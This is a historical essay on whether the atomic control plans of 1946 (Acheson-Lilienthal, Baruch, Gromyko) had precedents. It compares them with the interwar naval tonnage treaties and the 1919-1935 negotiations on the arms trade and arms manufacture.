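# International control of weapons: did the atomic plans of 1946 have precedents?

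## What international control means, and the atomic plans of 1946

International control of a weapon means giving a body above states real powers over the weapon, or over the materials and plants used to make it. The best-known proposals for it date from 1946. American atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and in January 1946 the General Assembly of the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping such bombs out of future wars. The United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry. The Soviet Union responded with a draft treaty to ban the bomb. Neither government accepted the other's plan, the talks gradually came to an end over the next three years, and both countries built large nuclear arsenals.

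In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) look to this episode for lessons about governing new technologies. They treat it as exceptional, writing that "no other armaments were subject to such proposals in the 1940s", and support this by citing Patrick Morgan, who wrote a general theory of arms control.

The claim covers only one decade, so a scheme from the 1920s or 1930s cannot refute it. It also follows a comparison with other "serious" discussions of international governance, which Zaidi and Dafoe define as those that diplomats took up. A scheme that never went beyond a study group or a ministry therefore does not count against it either.

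The strength of the claim depends on what "such" covers. Zaidi and Dafoe name two features that made the atomic plans radical for their time: wide-ranging agreements that bound states, and international organisations powerful enough to police them. If "such" refers only to these features, a proposal for strong international inspection of another weapon would be a counterexample, even if states kept all their arms and factories. If it also covers what they describe next, an international body that owns mines and runs reactors, a counterexample must involve ownership, and the claim is much harder to refute. They do not say which reading they intend. They do point to a possible rival in a footnote, suggesting that efforts to control aviation may be the next best analogy and citing Zaidi's article on aviation proposals from 1920 to 1945, a period that includes half of the decade in question.

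### Kinds of control, and five questions

Governments have restrained weapons in ways that differ greatly in how much a state must give up. The least restrictive is a ban on use, under which states promise not to use a weapon in war but may still lawfully make and store it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, prohibited the use of chemical weapons but left states free to own them (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Numerical limits are agreed ceilings on the number or size of a given kind of weapon that each state may have. Under an inspection regime, states keep their arms and industry but must report on them and admit international inspectors. International ownership or management requires states to give up the most, because an international body holds or runs the dangerous materials, plants or forces.

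Only inspection and international ownership count as international control in the strict sense, because a treaty can ban the use of weapons or limit their numbers even if no international body administers it. The older terms "disarmament" and "arms control" can each cover more than one of these kinds of measure. Disarmament means removing or reducing weapons, while arms control means any agreed restraint on them, and a state can accept many such restraints without reducing its arsenal.

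Five questions bring out how deep a particular plan went:

1. Who owns or runs the dangerous thing, the states or an international body?
2. Does control reach civilian industry? The question matters most for dual-use technologies, which serve both civilian and military ends.
3. What may inspectors do? They might only read reports, or visit declared sites, or search wherever they suspect something.
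4. Can a veto block enforcement? In the United Nations, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China in 1946) could stop a decision of the Council alone.
5. Are all states bound, or only some, such as the losers of a war?

Plans also differ in how far they got. A rough scale has four steps: a private scheme, an internal government paper, an official proposal to other governments, and a treaty in force. The early history of atomic control, as Zaidi and Dafoe tell it, includes examples of the first three, but no treaty followed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his ideas for international control to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, recommended the free exchange of scientific information and international inspection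 in a memorandum for the Secretary of War. In December 1945 the State Department presented a plan to the Soviet government in Moscow.

How far a proposal advanced on this scale is a poor guide to whether the governments negotiating it were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet government valued the talks for much the same reason.

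### The Commission's mandate

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow on 27 December 1945 to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it by a resolution of 24 January 1946. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council, plus Canada. The American delegate read out the commission's terms of reference in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch 1946), the speech presenting his government's proposals. The commission was to make specific proposals on four matters: the exchange of basic scientific information, control of atomic energy to keep it peaceful, safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", and the elimination from national armaments of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction".

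The words about other weapons bear on the uniqueness claim. The United Nations did not define weapons of mass destruction until 1948, but in 1946 people already had gas and germ weapons in mind, and the resolution gave the Commission authority to propose measures against them. The Commission worked out a detailed plan only for atomic energy. American planners had set the other weapons aside before it met. In a memorandum of early 1946, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) left gas and biological warfare out of their analysis because "their elimination is a somewhat separate problem". Baruch gave these weapons more weight in his speech. He said that before a country gave up any winning weapon, it would need a guarantee of safety against illegal users of gas and germ weapons as well as atomic ones. But the fourteen measures he proposed dealt only with atomic energy, and for the other weapons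 he offered the hope that success with atomic energy would make it possible to preclude their use too. At least on the American side, then, the concentration on atomic energy was a choice that the mandate did not require.

### Why inspection alone would not do

The American plan grew out of a study that Secretary of State James Byrnes ordered in January 1946. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. It included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the consultants' unanimous conclusions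 on 16 March. It soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants first considered inspection, as most people did at the time, but decided against it. They reasoned that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, one of the two materials for a bomb. (The other is uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that separation plants extract from the common metal.) If states may run such plants and have only promised not to make bombs, an inspector who finds a working reactor learns very little, and still has to find out what its owners do with the plutonium and what they intend.

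That would take inspectors who knew as much as the people they were watching, because the field was changing fast and nobody can look for a process whose principle he has never heard of. The consultants doubted that first-rate scientists would accept what they called an "immense and dreary task", and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, a type of uranium separation plant, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check individuals of any rank as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students worked. Trade secrets would leak. Barnard and colleagues thought all this would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

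The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's main concern was rivalry between governments. If each country ran its own plants under foreign inspection, each government would suspect others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Governments would also compete for uranium, even harder than they already competed for oil.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reached a similar view for different reasons. They saw no realistic system of inspection that would guarantee against bomb-making, doubted that any great power would trust foreign inspectors' reports, and observed that even 99 per cent effectiveness was no guarantee. They still wanted the search for a system to continue, because the alternative was an arms race.

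Later experience gives the consultants a good deal of support. States later adopted inspection of nationally owned plants under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, Ozga (2001) compared that system with the principles of the 1940s and concluded that its departures from them weakened it in the ways the earlier analysts had predicted. But she also found that the officials who built it knew about the weaknesses and thought an imperfect system better than none. The consultants had shown that inspection could not give full security, but governments later disagreed with them about whether it was worth having anyway.

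### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants' solution was to change what counted as a violation. If only an international agency may mine uranium, then anyone else who opens a uranium mine has broken the law, whatever he plans to do with the ore. In the words of Barnard and colleagues, it is "not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Inspectors then have to notice a mine, a reactor or a separation plant that should not exist, which is much easier than judging intentions.

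The scheme needed a bottleneck that an agency could control, and the consultants believed that the raw materials provided one. Uranium was the only substance found in nature that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, could yield bomb material only when used with a fair amount of uranium. The consultants assumed that both metals occurred in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, so an agency would have a limited number of places to survey and control. But by the 1950s, Summerscales notes, prospectors had found that uranium was more abundant than people had thought, and controlling the mines no longer looked workable.

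The consultants did not want the agency to run everything. A complete monopoly, they wrote, "would be hard to live under", and it would repeat many of the frictions of inspection. So they divided the field. An activity was "dangerous" if it went a substantial way towards solving one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. On this test the dangerous activities were

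- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium in the isotope 235;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

"Safe" activities included the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, small research reactors and, with some supervision, certain power reactors. States and private firms could carry out these activities under licence. The consultants stressed that the line between safe and dangerous activities was not sharp and would move as knowledge grew.

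A new body under the United Nations, the Atomic Development Authority, would handle all the dangerous activities. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium ores, do all the mining and refining, and own and run the reactors and separation plants, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives. Because it would build and improve plants, it could attract good scientists and keep up with the technology it had to police.

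The Authority's ownership also solved part of the access problem. It would lease fuel to licensed reactors, and the leases would give its engineers the right to visit them, often with useful advice to offer. For places outside these arrangements, the consultants suggested that the Authority take its suspicions to an international body such as the International Court. If the judges found the case good enough, they would ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. The consultants admitted that this idea raised many unanswered questions, and they did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

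A state might also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think that international guards could stop it. They proposed spreading mines, plants and stockpiles across countries in what they called a strategic balance, so that if one government seized the facilities in its territory, others would have similar ones within reach. They estimated that the offender would then need a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect a war, and the seizure itself would have warned everyone. If the plan collapsed, it would in effect fall back on ordinary deterrence, with the major powers starting an arms race from roughly equal positions.

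That balance would arrive only at the end. The Authority would begin by surveying and controlling raw materials, then take over production plants, and move into explosives last. The United States would release its secrets in matching stages. It would not have to stop making bombs as soon as the plan was adopted or the Authority founded. Acheson's committee left that date to a later decision by the American government. The committee estimated that the information needed for the first talks might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. Barnard and colleagues assured their readers that the United States would still be ahead if the plan broke down during the transition, an assurance that was bound to look different from Moscow.

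One technical belief carried more weight in the plan than its authors may have realised. They thought that plutonium and uranium-235 could be "denatured", that is, mixed with something that spoiled them for bombs without spoiling them as reactor fuel. They granted that a state could remove the additive, but only with complex plant and considerable skill. Zaidi and Dafoe state flatly that denaturing is not technically possible. (For uranium a weaker version survives: fuel diluted with the common isotope needs enriching again before it can serve in a bomb. Plutonium has no comparable practical remedy.)

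The mistake mattered because the consultants classed any installation with large amounts of undenatured material as dangerous. They expected about half of all atomic power to come from licensed national and private reactors running on denatured fuel. Without denaturing, many of those reactors would have counted as dangerous by the consultants' own test. The Authority would then have had to own most of the atomic power industry, which comes close to the monopoly the consultants had wanted to avoid, or fall back on the kind of inspection they had rejected.

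### What Baruch changed

Byrnes published the report as a basis for discussion, not as policy. An altered version became policy through Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States on the Commission, and who presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority, its monopoly on research into explosives, the worldwide spread of plants and the argument that an unauthorised plant is itself a danger signal. He was more careful than the consultants about denaturing, and said that the public seemed to have overestimated it as a safety measure.

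Baruch's largest addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance and as certain as possible, for five offences: possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He suggested that individuals might be tried for these crimes, as German leaders then were at Nuremberg. Since the United Nations Charter allowed penalties only if all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed, he also called for an exception in atomic matters: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate in the Council would use up that time.

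Baruch's clause might not have achieved much, since with or without it the same governments would have had to decide whether to fight. *Time* magazine reported in *Faces to the Sun*, its article on the speech, that delegates were privately calling it "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Months before the speech, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had expected the veto to prevent United Nations sanctions, and had concluded that the other states would then have to agree among themselves on what to do.

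The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected any system that depended on good faith. It relied on early warning and on the freedom of other states to act on it, alone or together. Baruch wanted a legal guarantee that somebody would act. Summerscales contrasts the report's "trust-based" regulation with Baruch's reliance on enforcement, but the report depended less on trust than this contrast suggests.

Baruch also softened the terms on property. The consultants had proposed that the Authority own or lease all ores and do all the mining. Baruch instead spoke of bringing ores under its "dominion", with controls that would vary with geology and economics, and of "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. He wanted as little interference as possible with private and corporate business. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as handing mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is vaguer.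 In it, Baruch still described tight control of raw materials as "a keystone of the plan", and he did not specify who would do the mining.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that the order of the plan's steps gave the United States a less visible advantage, which they call a "hidden U.S. veto". The plan began with a survey of raw materials, which would have exposed Soviet resources while the Americans gave up little. The United States could then have withdrawn with little loss.

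### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a draft convention on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He summarised its terms again two years later at the UN Security Council (*Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, would forbid their production and storage, and would destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. A violation would count as a most serious crime against humanity, and each state would pass laws within six months to punish offenders. The Security Council's veto would stay. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and another to see that states kept the agreement.

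Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, so the convention would have disarmed it in three months, before any system of control existed. This was almost exactly the reverse of the order in Baruch's plan. The United States found the convention as unacceptable as the Soviet Union found Baruch's plan.

Gromyko told the Council in 1948 that governments had to agree on a prohibition before there was anything to control, because the only purpose control could have was to enforce one. To the objection that states might break a ban without controls, he replied that one could say the same of any treaty. That is true, but some broken treaties do far more harm than others, and his critics could cite recent cases. *Soviet's Proposal*, a news report of July 1946 in the *Otago Daily Times*, summarised the reply of the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, that thirty countries had signed the 1925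 protocol against gas and bacteria, but all the major states had gone on with research and held great stocks before and during the war.

In 1947 the Soviet government moved from proposing a ban to proposing an inspection regime. On 11 June its delegation proposed an International Control Commission with its own staff, who would inspect mines and atomic plants periodically, check stocks and accounts, and make special visits where they suspected a violation. The plants would remain in national hands, and the Control Commission could only recommend penalties to the Security Council. The American consultants had examined this kind of arrangement first and found it inadequate.

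Gromyko never accepted international ownership. In his 1948 speech he described the Baruch Plan as "a sort of international trust" under American control, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders. Both sides had self-interested motives, but the Soviet concern had some basis, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations at the time. It is harder to establish how much the Soviet leaders wanted any agreement. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

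### The vote of 30 December 1946

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe, in their historical overview, place the final vote in the Security Council, but sources from the day of the vote place it in the Atomic Energy Commission. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported from the meeting at Lake Success, New York, that the Commission had adopted its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported the same body and vote count in a cable home that evening. The number of delegations also points to the Commission, because twelve took part and the Council had only eleven members. The Council was still discussing the report on 14 February 1947, according to the record of its *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (UN Security Council, 1947).

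No member of the Commission had a veto, so the two abstentions did not stop the report from going forward to the Council. There, the Soviet Union could veto any plan it opposed.

The ten states approved a report of some 85 pages with findings and recommendations for a treaty, not a treaty text. According to Kihss's summary, it recommended an international agency that would itself manage the crucial plants for nuclear fuel, with inspection and licensing at other stages. It also recommended banning national atomic weapons as one part of a wider treaty, and no longer letting the veto protect wilful violators. It added that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the Charter.

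Kihss thought the veto over punishments was the only major point on which the Soviet Union still differed. He had some reason to, since Molotov had already agreed that the control agency could take its day-to-day decisions by majority. But according to the Australian cable, Gromyko raised two further objections at the same meeting. He complained that the report did not place the control system within that of the Security Council, and he insisted that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons must come first. Gromyko also asked for an early convention against atomic "and other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". So the 1946 negotiations did include a proposal about other weapons, but only for a ban, without international ownership or a plan for managing the industries behind those weapons.

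Over the next eighteen months the majority worked out its plan in more detail, and its differences with the Soviet proposals became clearer but did not narrow. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists measures the majority was ready to accept, including aerial and ground surveys, warrants for searches of private or restricted places, and a rule that military reservations would not be exempt. The main Soviet counterpart was periodic inspection.

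In its third report, of 17 May 1948, the Commission informed the Security Council that it was deadlocked. The United States proposed suspending the Commission's work, and most of its members supported the proposal. Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, told the Council that the proposal was meant to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on excluding atomic weapons from national armaments. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the Commission stopped meeting that year. The General Assembly formally dissolved it in January 1952.

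### The atomic plans as a benchmark

The five questions give the following answers for the three plans of 1946.

| Question | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (March) | Baruch Plan (June) | Soviet draft convention (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | The Authority owns or leases ores and owns stockpiles and production plants | The Authority manages or owns dangerous plants and has "dominion" over ores | States |
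| Does control reach civilian industry? | Yes, from the mine onwards, with licences for safe activities | Yes, with as little interference in private business as possible | Not in the draft; from June 1947, through inspection |
| What may inspectors do? | Survey for ores, visit licensed reactors, ask a court for access elsewhere | Enter and leave freely as the Authority's representatives, and inspect all other atomic activities | Nothing specified; from June 1947, periodic visits and special ones on suspicion |
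| Can a veto block enforcement? | Left open | No | Yes |
| Are all states bound? | Yes, with the United States giving up its lead by stages | Yes, by stages | Yes, including states outside the United Nations |

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report is at the second step on the scale of seriousness, as a government paper that became public, and the other two plans are official proposals. None became a treaty. The report went furthest on international ownership, but no government ever adopted it in full as policy. The official American plan was looser about mines and stricter about punishment. The atomic controls that did come into force, those of the IAEA, left plants in national hands.

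A full precedent for the Baruch Plan would be an official proposal for an international body that would own or manage the means of making a weapon, have authority over civilian industry, act without being subject to a veto, and bind the great powers as well as other states. A case from before 1940 that met all these conditions would not contradict the sentence by Zaidi and Dafoe, but would make it much less interesting. One from the 1940s that reached the diplomatic level would refute it. Cases that meet only two or three of the conditions are harder to weigh, and which conditions they meet matters more than how many.

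## Warships and arms factories between the wars

Between the world wars, governments tried to restrain both warships and the arms industry without placing either under international ownership. The leading naval powers agreed on numerical limits for warships, which lasted from 1922 to 1936 without any inspectors. Governments also negotiated on and off from 1919 to 1935 over arms factories and the arms trade. By the end, most of those taking part were willing to admit foreign inspectors to their factories, but the talks produced no treaty.

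### Ceilings on battleships

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which dealt mainly with capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), on 6 February 1922. In the official text from the British foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1924), the five powers agreed to "abandon their respective capital ship building programmes" and to build new capital ships only to replace old ones. The treaty capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed to start no capital ships for ten years. The first article of the 1930 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction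 of Naval Armament*, extended this pause to cover 1931 to 1936.

Dividing each ceiling by the largest permitted ship gives fleets of fifteen, fifteen, nine, five and five ships. (The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* puts the ratio for the first three powers at 15:15:10, which slightly overstates Japan's share.) According to the museum, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* reports that Japan began the talks with 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States and 18 per cent as much national income. A ratio of 60 per cent was therefore much better than Japan could have expected from an unrestricted arms race.

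The treaty set up no commission to check any of this. Each government told the others when it laid down and finished a replacement ship, and gave the ship's tonnage and dimensions. Otherwise, governments relied on ordinary observation, since naval attachés visited ports, parliaments voted on naval budgets in public, and newspapers reported launches. A battleship took about three years to build, and only a few yards could do it, so a government had little chance of adding one in secret.

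Tonnage was harder to check than the number of ships, and the powers first had to agree on how to measure it. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, the obvious method was to weigh a ship with some fraction of its fuel, water and ammunition aboard, but the Americans objected. Their ships needed a lot of fuel to cross the Pacific, and counting it would have left less weight for armour or guns. The treaty therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, stores and ammunition but without fuel.

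### A worked example: aircraft carriers

Navies planned their aircraft carriers around the treaty's tonnage limits. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each and Japan 81,000. It limited a single carrier to 27,000 tons, or up to 33,000 if its owner converted it from a capital ship already under construction instead of scrapping that ship.

The United States converted two battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, into carriers and counted them at 33,000 tons each, which left 69,000 tons. The navy could have built two more carriers of the maximum size, with 15,000 tons to spare. Instead it first planned five small ones of 13,800 tons each, which would have used the remaining tonnage exactly. The first of these, the *Ranger*, proved too small, and the navy changed its plans.

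Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* into carriers and declared them at 26,900 tons each, which left 27,200 tons of its carrier allowance. But the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so lighter ones did not count towards the total. Japan therefore designed its next carrier, the *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000 tons. The London treaty of 1930 ended this exemption by counting carriers of any size.

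### Substitution, cheating and Japan's exit

The same thing happened on a larger scale with cruisers. The Washington treaty allowed them up to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their total tonnage. Navies that could no longer compete in battleships began to build cruisers of the maximum size, which became the normal size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a remedy. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The limits for cruisers with 8-inch guns were 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. France and Italy did not join this part of the agreement.

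Countries cheated mostly by understating the weight of their ships, which outsiders could count but not weigh. Japan announced its *Mogami* class of cruisers at 8,500 tons, but the ships were well above that. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar after an accident, and the British discovered by luck that it was heavier than the 10,000 tons Italy had declared. A right to inspect ships in dock would probably have exposed much of this cheating, although an excess of a thousand tons or two did little to change the balance between fleets.

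Japan's departure mattered far more, and it was legal. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, which ended the treaty for all five powers at the end of 1936. Japan wanted equality, and in March 1935 the American ambassador in Tokyo found the Japanese "intransigent in their stand for parity", according to the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers*, a digest of that year's diplomatic correspondence. Britain was already looking for something less offensive to Japan, and that July the First Lord of the Admiralty announced that Britain was giving up ratios.

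The next conference met in London from December 1935 to March 1936 (U.S. Department of State, *London Naval Conference, 1935*), but the Japanese delegates walked out in January. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty in March, which Italy joined only in 1938. It set no ceilings on total tonnage, but it limited the size and guns of individual ships and required governments to give advance notice of what they meant to build. A month before the conference ended, the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, was considering an even weaker fallback. In *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)* (1936), he suggested that the powers could make a gentleman's agreement to notify each other whenever they decided to lay down a naval vessel of more than 100 tons, and then invite Japan to do the same.

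### Why the limits held for as long as they did

One explanation for the success of the 1920s is that capital ships were so large, expensive and few that informal checks were enough. Any violation big enough to matter would have been discovered years before the ship was ready to fight. The record partly supports this. Nobody is known to have built a secret capital ship while the ceilings were in force, and the cheating that did occur was in tonnage, which was hardest to see.

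But battleships were no smaller or more numerous in 1937 than in 1922, and the limits on them had ended by then. Critics of the first explanation therefore look to politics. The naval treaty was one of three main agreements reached at Washington, and the others committed the powers to respect each other's Pacific islands and the independence of China. The naval treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from building new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, so a smaller fleet was enough for Japan's purposes. Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931 broke up this settlement, and within four years Japan had renounced the naval limits too.

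Visibility also depended partly on whether a government was willing to let others look. Japan, once free of the treaties, laid down the battleship *Yamato* behind screens in 1937. It displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, and American naval intelligence underestimated both during the war. The political explanation for the collapse therefore seems the stronger of the two, while the nature of the ships explains why governments didn't need inspectors as long as they wanted the limits.

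### Two conventions on the arms trade

Rifles, shells and machine-guns are harder to control by treaty than battleships, because thousands of factories can make them or their parts and dealers can ship them anywhere. Governments first tried to control the arms trade, because it crossed borders and customs officers already watched it.

At the end of the First World War the victors had huge stocks of surplus weapons and did not want them sold into their colonies. A convention signed at Saint-Germain on 10 September 1919 banned the export of listed weapons without a government licence and restricted sales more tightly in certain zones, including the parts of Africa covered by an earlier treaty against the slave trade. The convention never came into general operation. The UK Parliament's *Convention for the control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition*, an entry in a treaty database, lists ratifications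 including China's in 1920 and Brazil's in 1922, but gives no date of entry into force. The United States signed but declined to ratify. It objected that the parties could license exports only to one another, so American firms would have to stop selling to Latin American states outside the convention. It also disliked the convention's links with the League of Nations, which it had refused to join. The other large producers did not want to give up business that American firms could take over.

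A second attempt followed at Geneva in 1925. Forty-four delegations negotiated for six weeks and concluded three agreements on 17 June, including the protocol against gas and bacteriological warfare, according to The Trench's history of the conference, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). The main convention would have allowed exports of war material only to governments or with their consent, and required states to publish figures for the trade. Britain ratified it on condition that nine of the principal arms-making countries did so as well. Eleven years after the conference, a minister told the House of Commons that only three had done so, according to Hansard (1936), the record of British parliamentary debates.

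As this condition shows, the main obstacle among the producers was each one's fear of losing trade to any rival left outside. States that bought their weapons abroad objected that a convention limited to trade would make their purchases public, while a country with its own factories could arm without publishing anything. Turkey and Poland were still making this complaint in 1935. Arms exports seem to have been inherently harder to regulate than warships. Political tension does not explain the failure very well, because the mid-1920s were the calmest years of the period and the naval treaty was then working.

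### The campaign against private arms makers

The only way to meet the buyers' complaint was to bring manufacture under the same rules, which many opponents of the arms makers wanted for other reasons. The League's Covenant described private manufacture of munitions as open to grave objections. Critics accused the firms of stirring up war scares, bribing officials, influencing newspapers and selling to both sides. A League committee worked on a convention in the later 1920s, but in August 1928 its members could not agree on a single text, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1928).

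The campaign peaked in the mid-1930s. A Senate committee under Gerald Nye held widely reported hearings on the American munitions industry from 1934, and in 1935 the British government appointed a Royal Commission to consider whether to ban private manufacture and replace it with a state monopoly. The commission advised against this in 1936. A state monopoly would have dealt with profiteering and bribery, but it was very different from international ownership. The factories would have passed from shareholders to the government that bought their guns, and the number of guns might not have changed.

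Some diplomats looked to international drug control for a model. In November 1932 Salvador de Madariaga, the Spanish representative on the League Council, proposed drawing the Disarmament Conference's attention to the League's experience with opium. The conference had been meeting in Geneva since February to negotiate general reductions in armaments. The League of Nations (1933) published a study of how far each part of the drug-control system, including the 1931 convention limiting drug manufacture, could be adapted to arms.

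### The American draft of 1934

By 1934 the conference was deadlocked on its main business, and its committee on the arms trade and manufacture was one of the few still active. In July the conference's president circulated the committee's new report and draft articles to the other governments, as the League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934) shows. On 20 November the United States proposed a full draft treaty based on this work. The treaty was meant to make every state's arms production and trade known. It left all factories with their owners and set no limit on the number of weapons a state could have.

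Under the draft, nobody could make war material without a government licence, valid for up to five years. Governments would send copies of the licences to a Permanent Disarmament Commission at Geneva, along with lists of orders received and an annual statement of what their factories had produced. Exports would need licences too, and the Commission would receive copies before the goods left. It would publish the figures every quarter.

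The Commission, with one member from each government, could also check the figures on the spot. It was entitled to examine every country's system of control at least once a year, through committees drawn mainly from neighbouring states. The country under inspection would give up its seat on the committee during the inspection but could send observers. If one state accused another of breaking the treaty, the Commission could order a special investigation by a two-thirds majority, and no government could veto that decision.

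These powers had narrow limits. In the first version, inspectors could only question people under oath and read documents. The Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that the Americans had amended the article on 26 February to add local inspection (Hansard, 1935). The committee's April text let inspectors examine weapons in the factories, but it exempted trade secrets, manufacturing processes and any weapon already delivered to the armed forces. An inspector could therefore count guns in a factory but not in a barracks, so a government could hide whatever it had bought before the treaty began. If the Commission found a violation, it could report and make recommendations.

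Some governments wanted to go further. France proposed that agents of the Commission live permanently in each country, ready to inspect at any moment. The Soviet Union wanted controls at the place of manufacture to be "real and rapid". It also proposed that governments refuse licences for weapons above any limits they had accepted in other agreements, so that the licensing system could later enforce disarmament.

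### Who wanted inspection, and who refused it

The American delegate, Hugh Wilson, saw that the inspection system was out of proportion to a treaty that restricted so little. *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*, a dispatch he sent with an early version of the text, explained that many states, France and Russia above all, cared more about inspection than about the rest of the treaty. Wilson also thought that the treaty's modest aims made inspection safer to accept, because a bad report would reveal a false return, which nobody would have to treat as the breach of a limit on armaments.

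France was interested in the arms convention because Germany was rearming in violation of the 1919 peace treaty. The French delegate, Aubert, told Wilson in February 1935 that France saw the convention as a test of whether control could work, before it agreed to any wider settlement that accepted German rearmament. Spain, Czechoslovakia and China also supported inspection, and by 27 March Wilson counted fourteen states in favour of the American draft.

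Britain led the opposition. Its delegate, Lord Stanhope, rejected on-the-spot inspection at the opening session on 14 February, and Wilson telegraphed that evening that this was "a severe shock to the meeting". William Strang, a British official, had told Wilson that he and Anthony Eden, the minister responsible for League affairs, had argued for inspection but the Cabinet had overruled them. Three weeks later Eden had to defend the Cabinet's position in the House of Commons.

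Eden argued (Hansard, 1935) that inspection belonged in a disarmament treaty, because states would need to know that nobody was building forbidden guns. The British government had promised in January 1934 to accept inspection in such a treaty. For a treaty that only required publicity, Eden thought returns checked at Geneva would be enough. When the Liberal leader Sir Herbert Samuel asked why a smaller treaty did not need checking as well, Eden replied, "There are no limitations." Samuel asked what would happen if a country made three times as many weapons as it declared and secretly shipped them abroad, and wondered whether the simplification Eden wanted might mean "nullification".

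Stanhope gave a fuller defence in the House of Lords on 3 April, also in Hansard (1935). Arms production is continuous, he said, so inspectors would have to visit each factory very often to know what it had made. If they found an error, the government could apologise and correct it, since it was free to make as many weapons as it liked. He said several countries would refuse to ratify a treaty with inspection unless it also limited arms, and he doubted that the American Senate would let a committee with Japanese members into American factories. He added that Britain did not want to give away "one of the greatest inducements we have to offer" before it got a treaty of limitation in return.

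Viscount Cecil, one of the founders of the League, replied that a government with a real objection to limiting its arms was most unlikely to change its mind for the sake of inspection. He also thought the Senate was unpredictable and might reject a small treaty as readily as a large one. Both men accepted that there should be some international guarantee that the returns were accurate, and Cecil thought on-the-spot inspection would be a better guarantee than questioning officials at Geneva.

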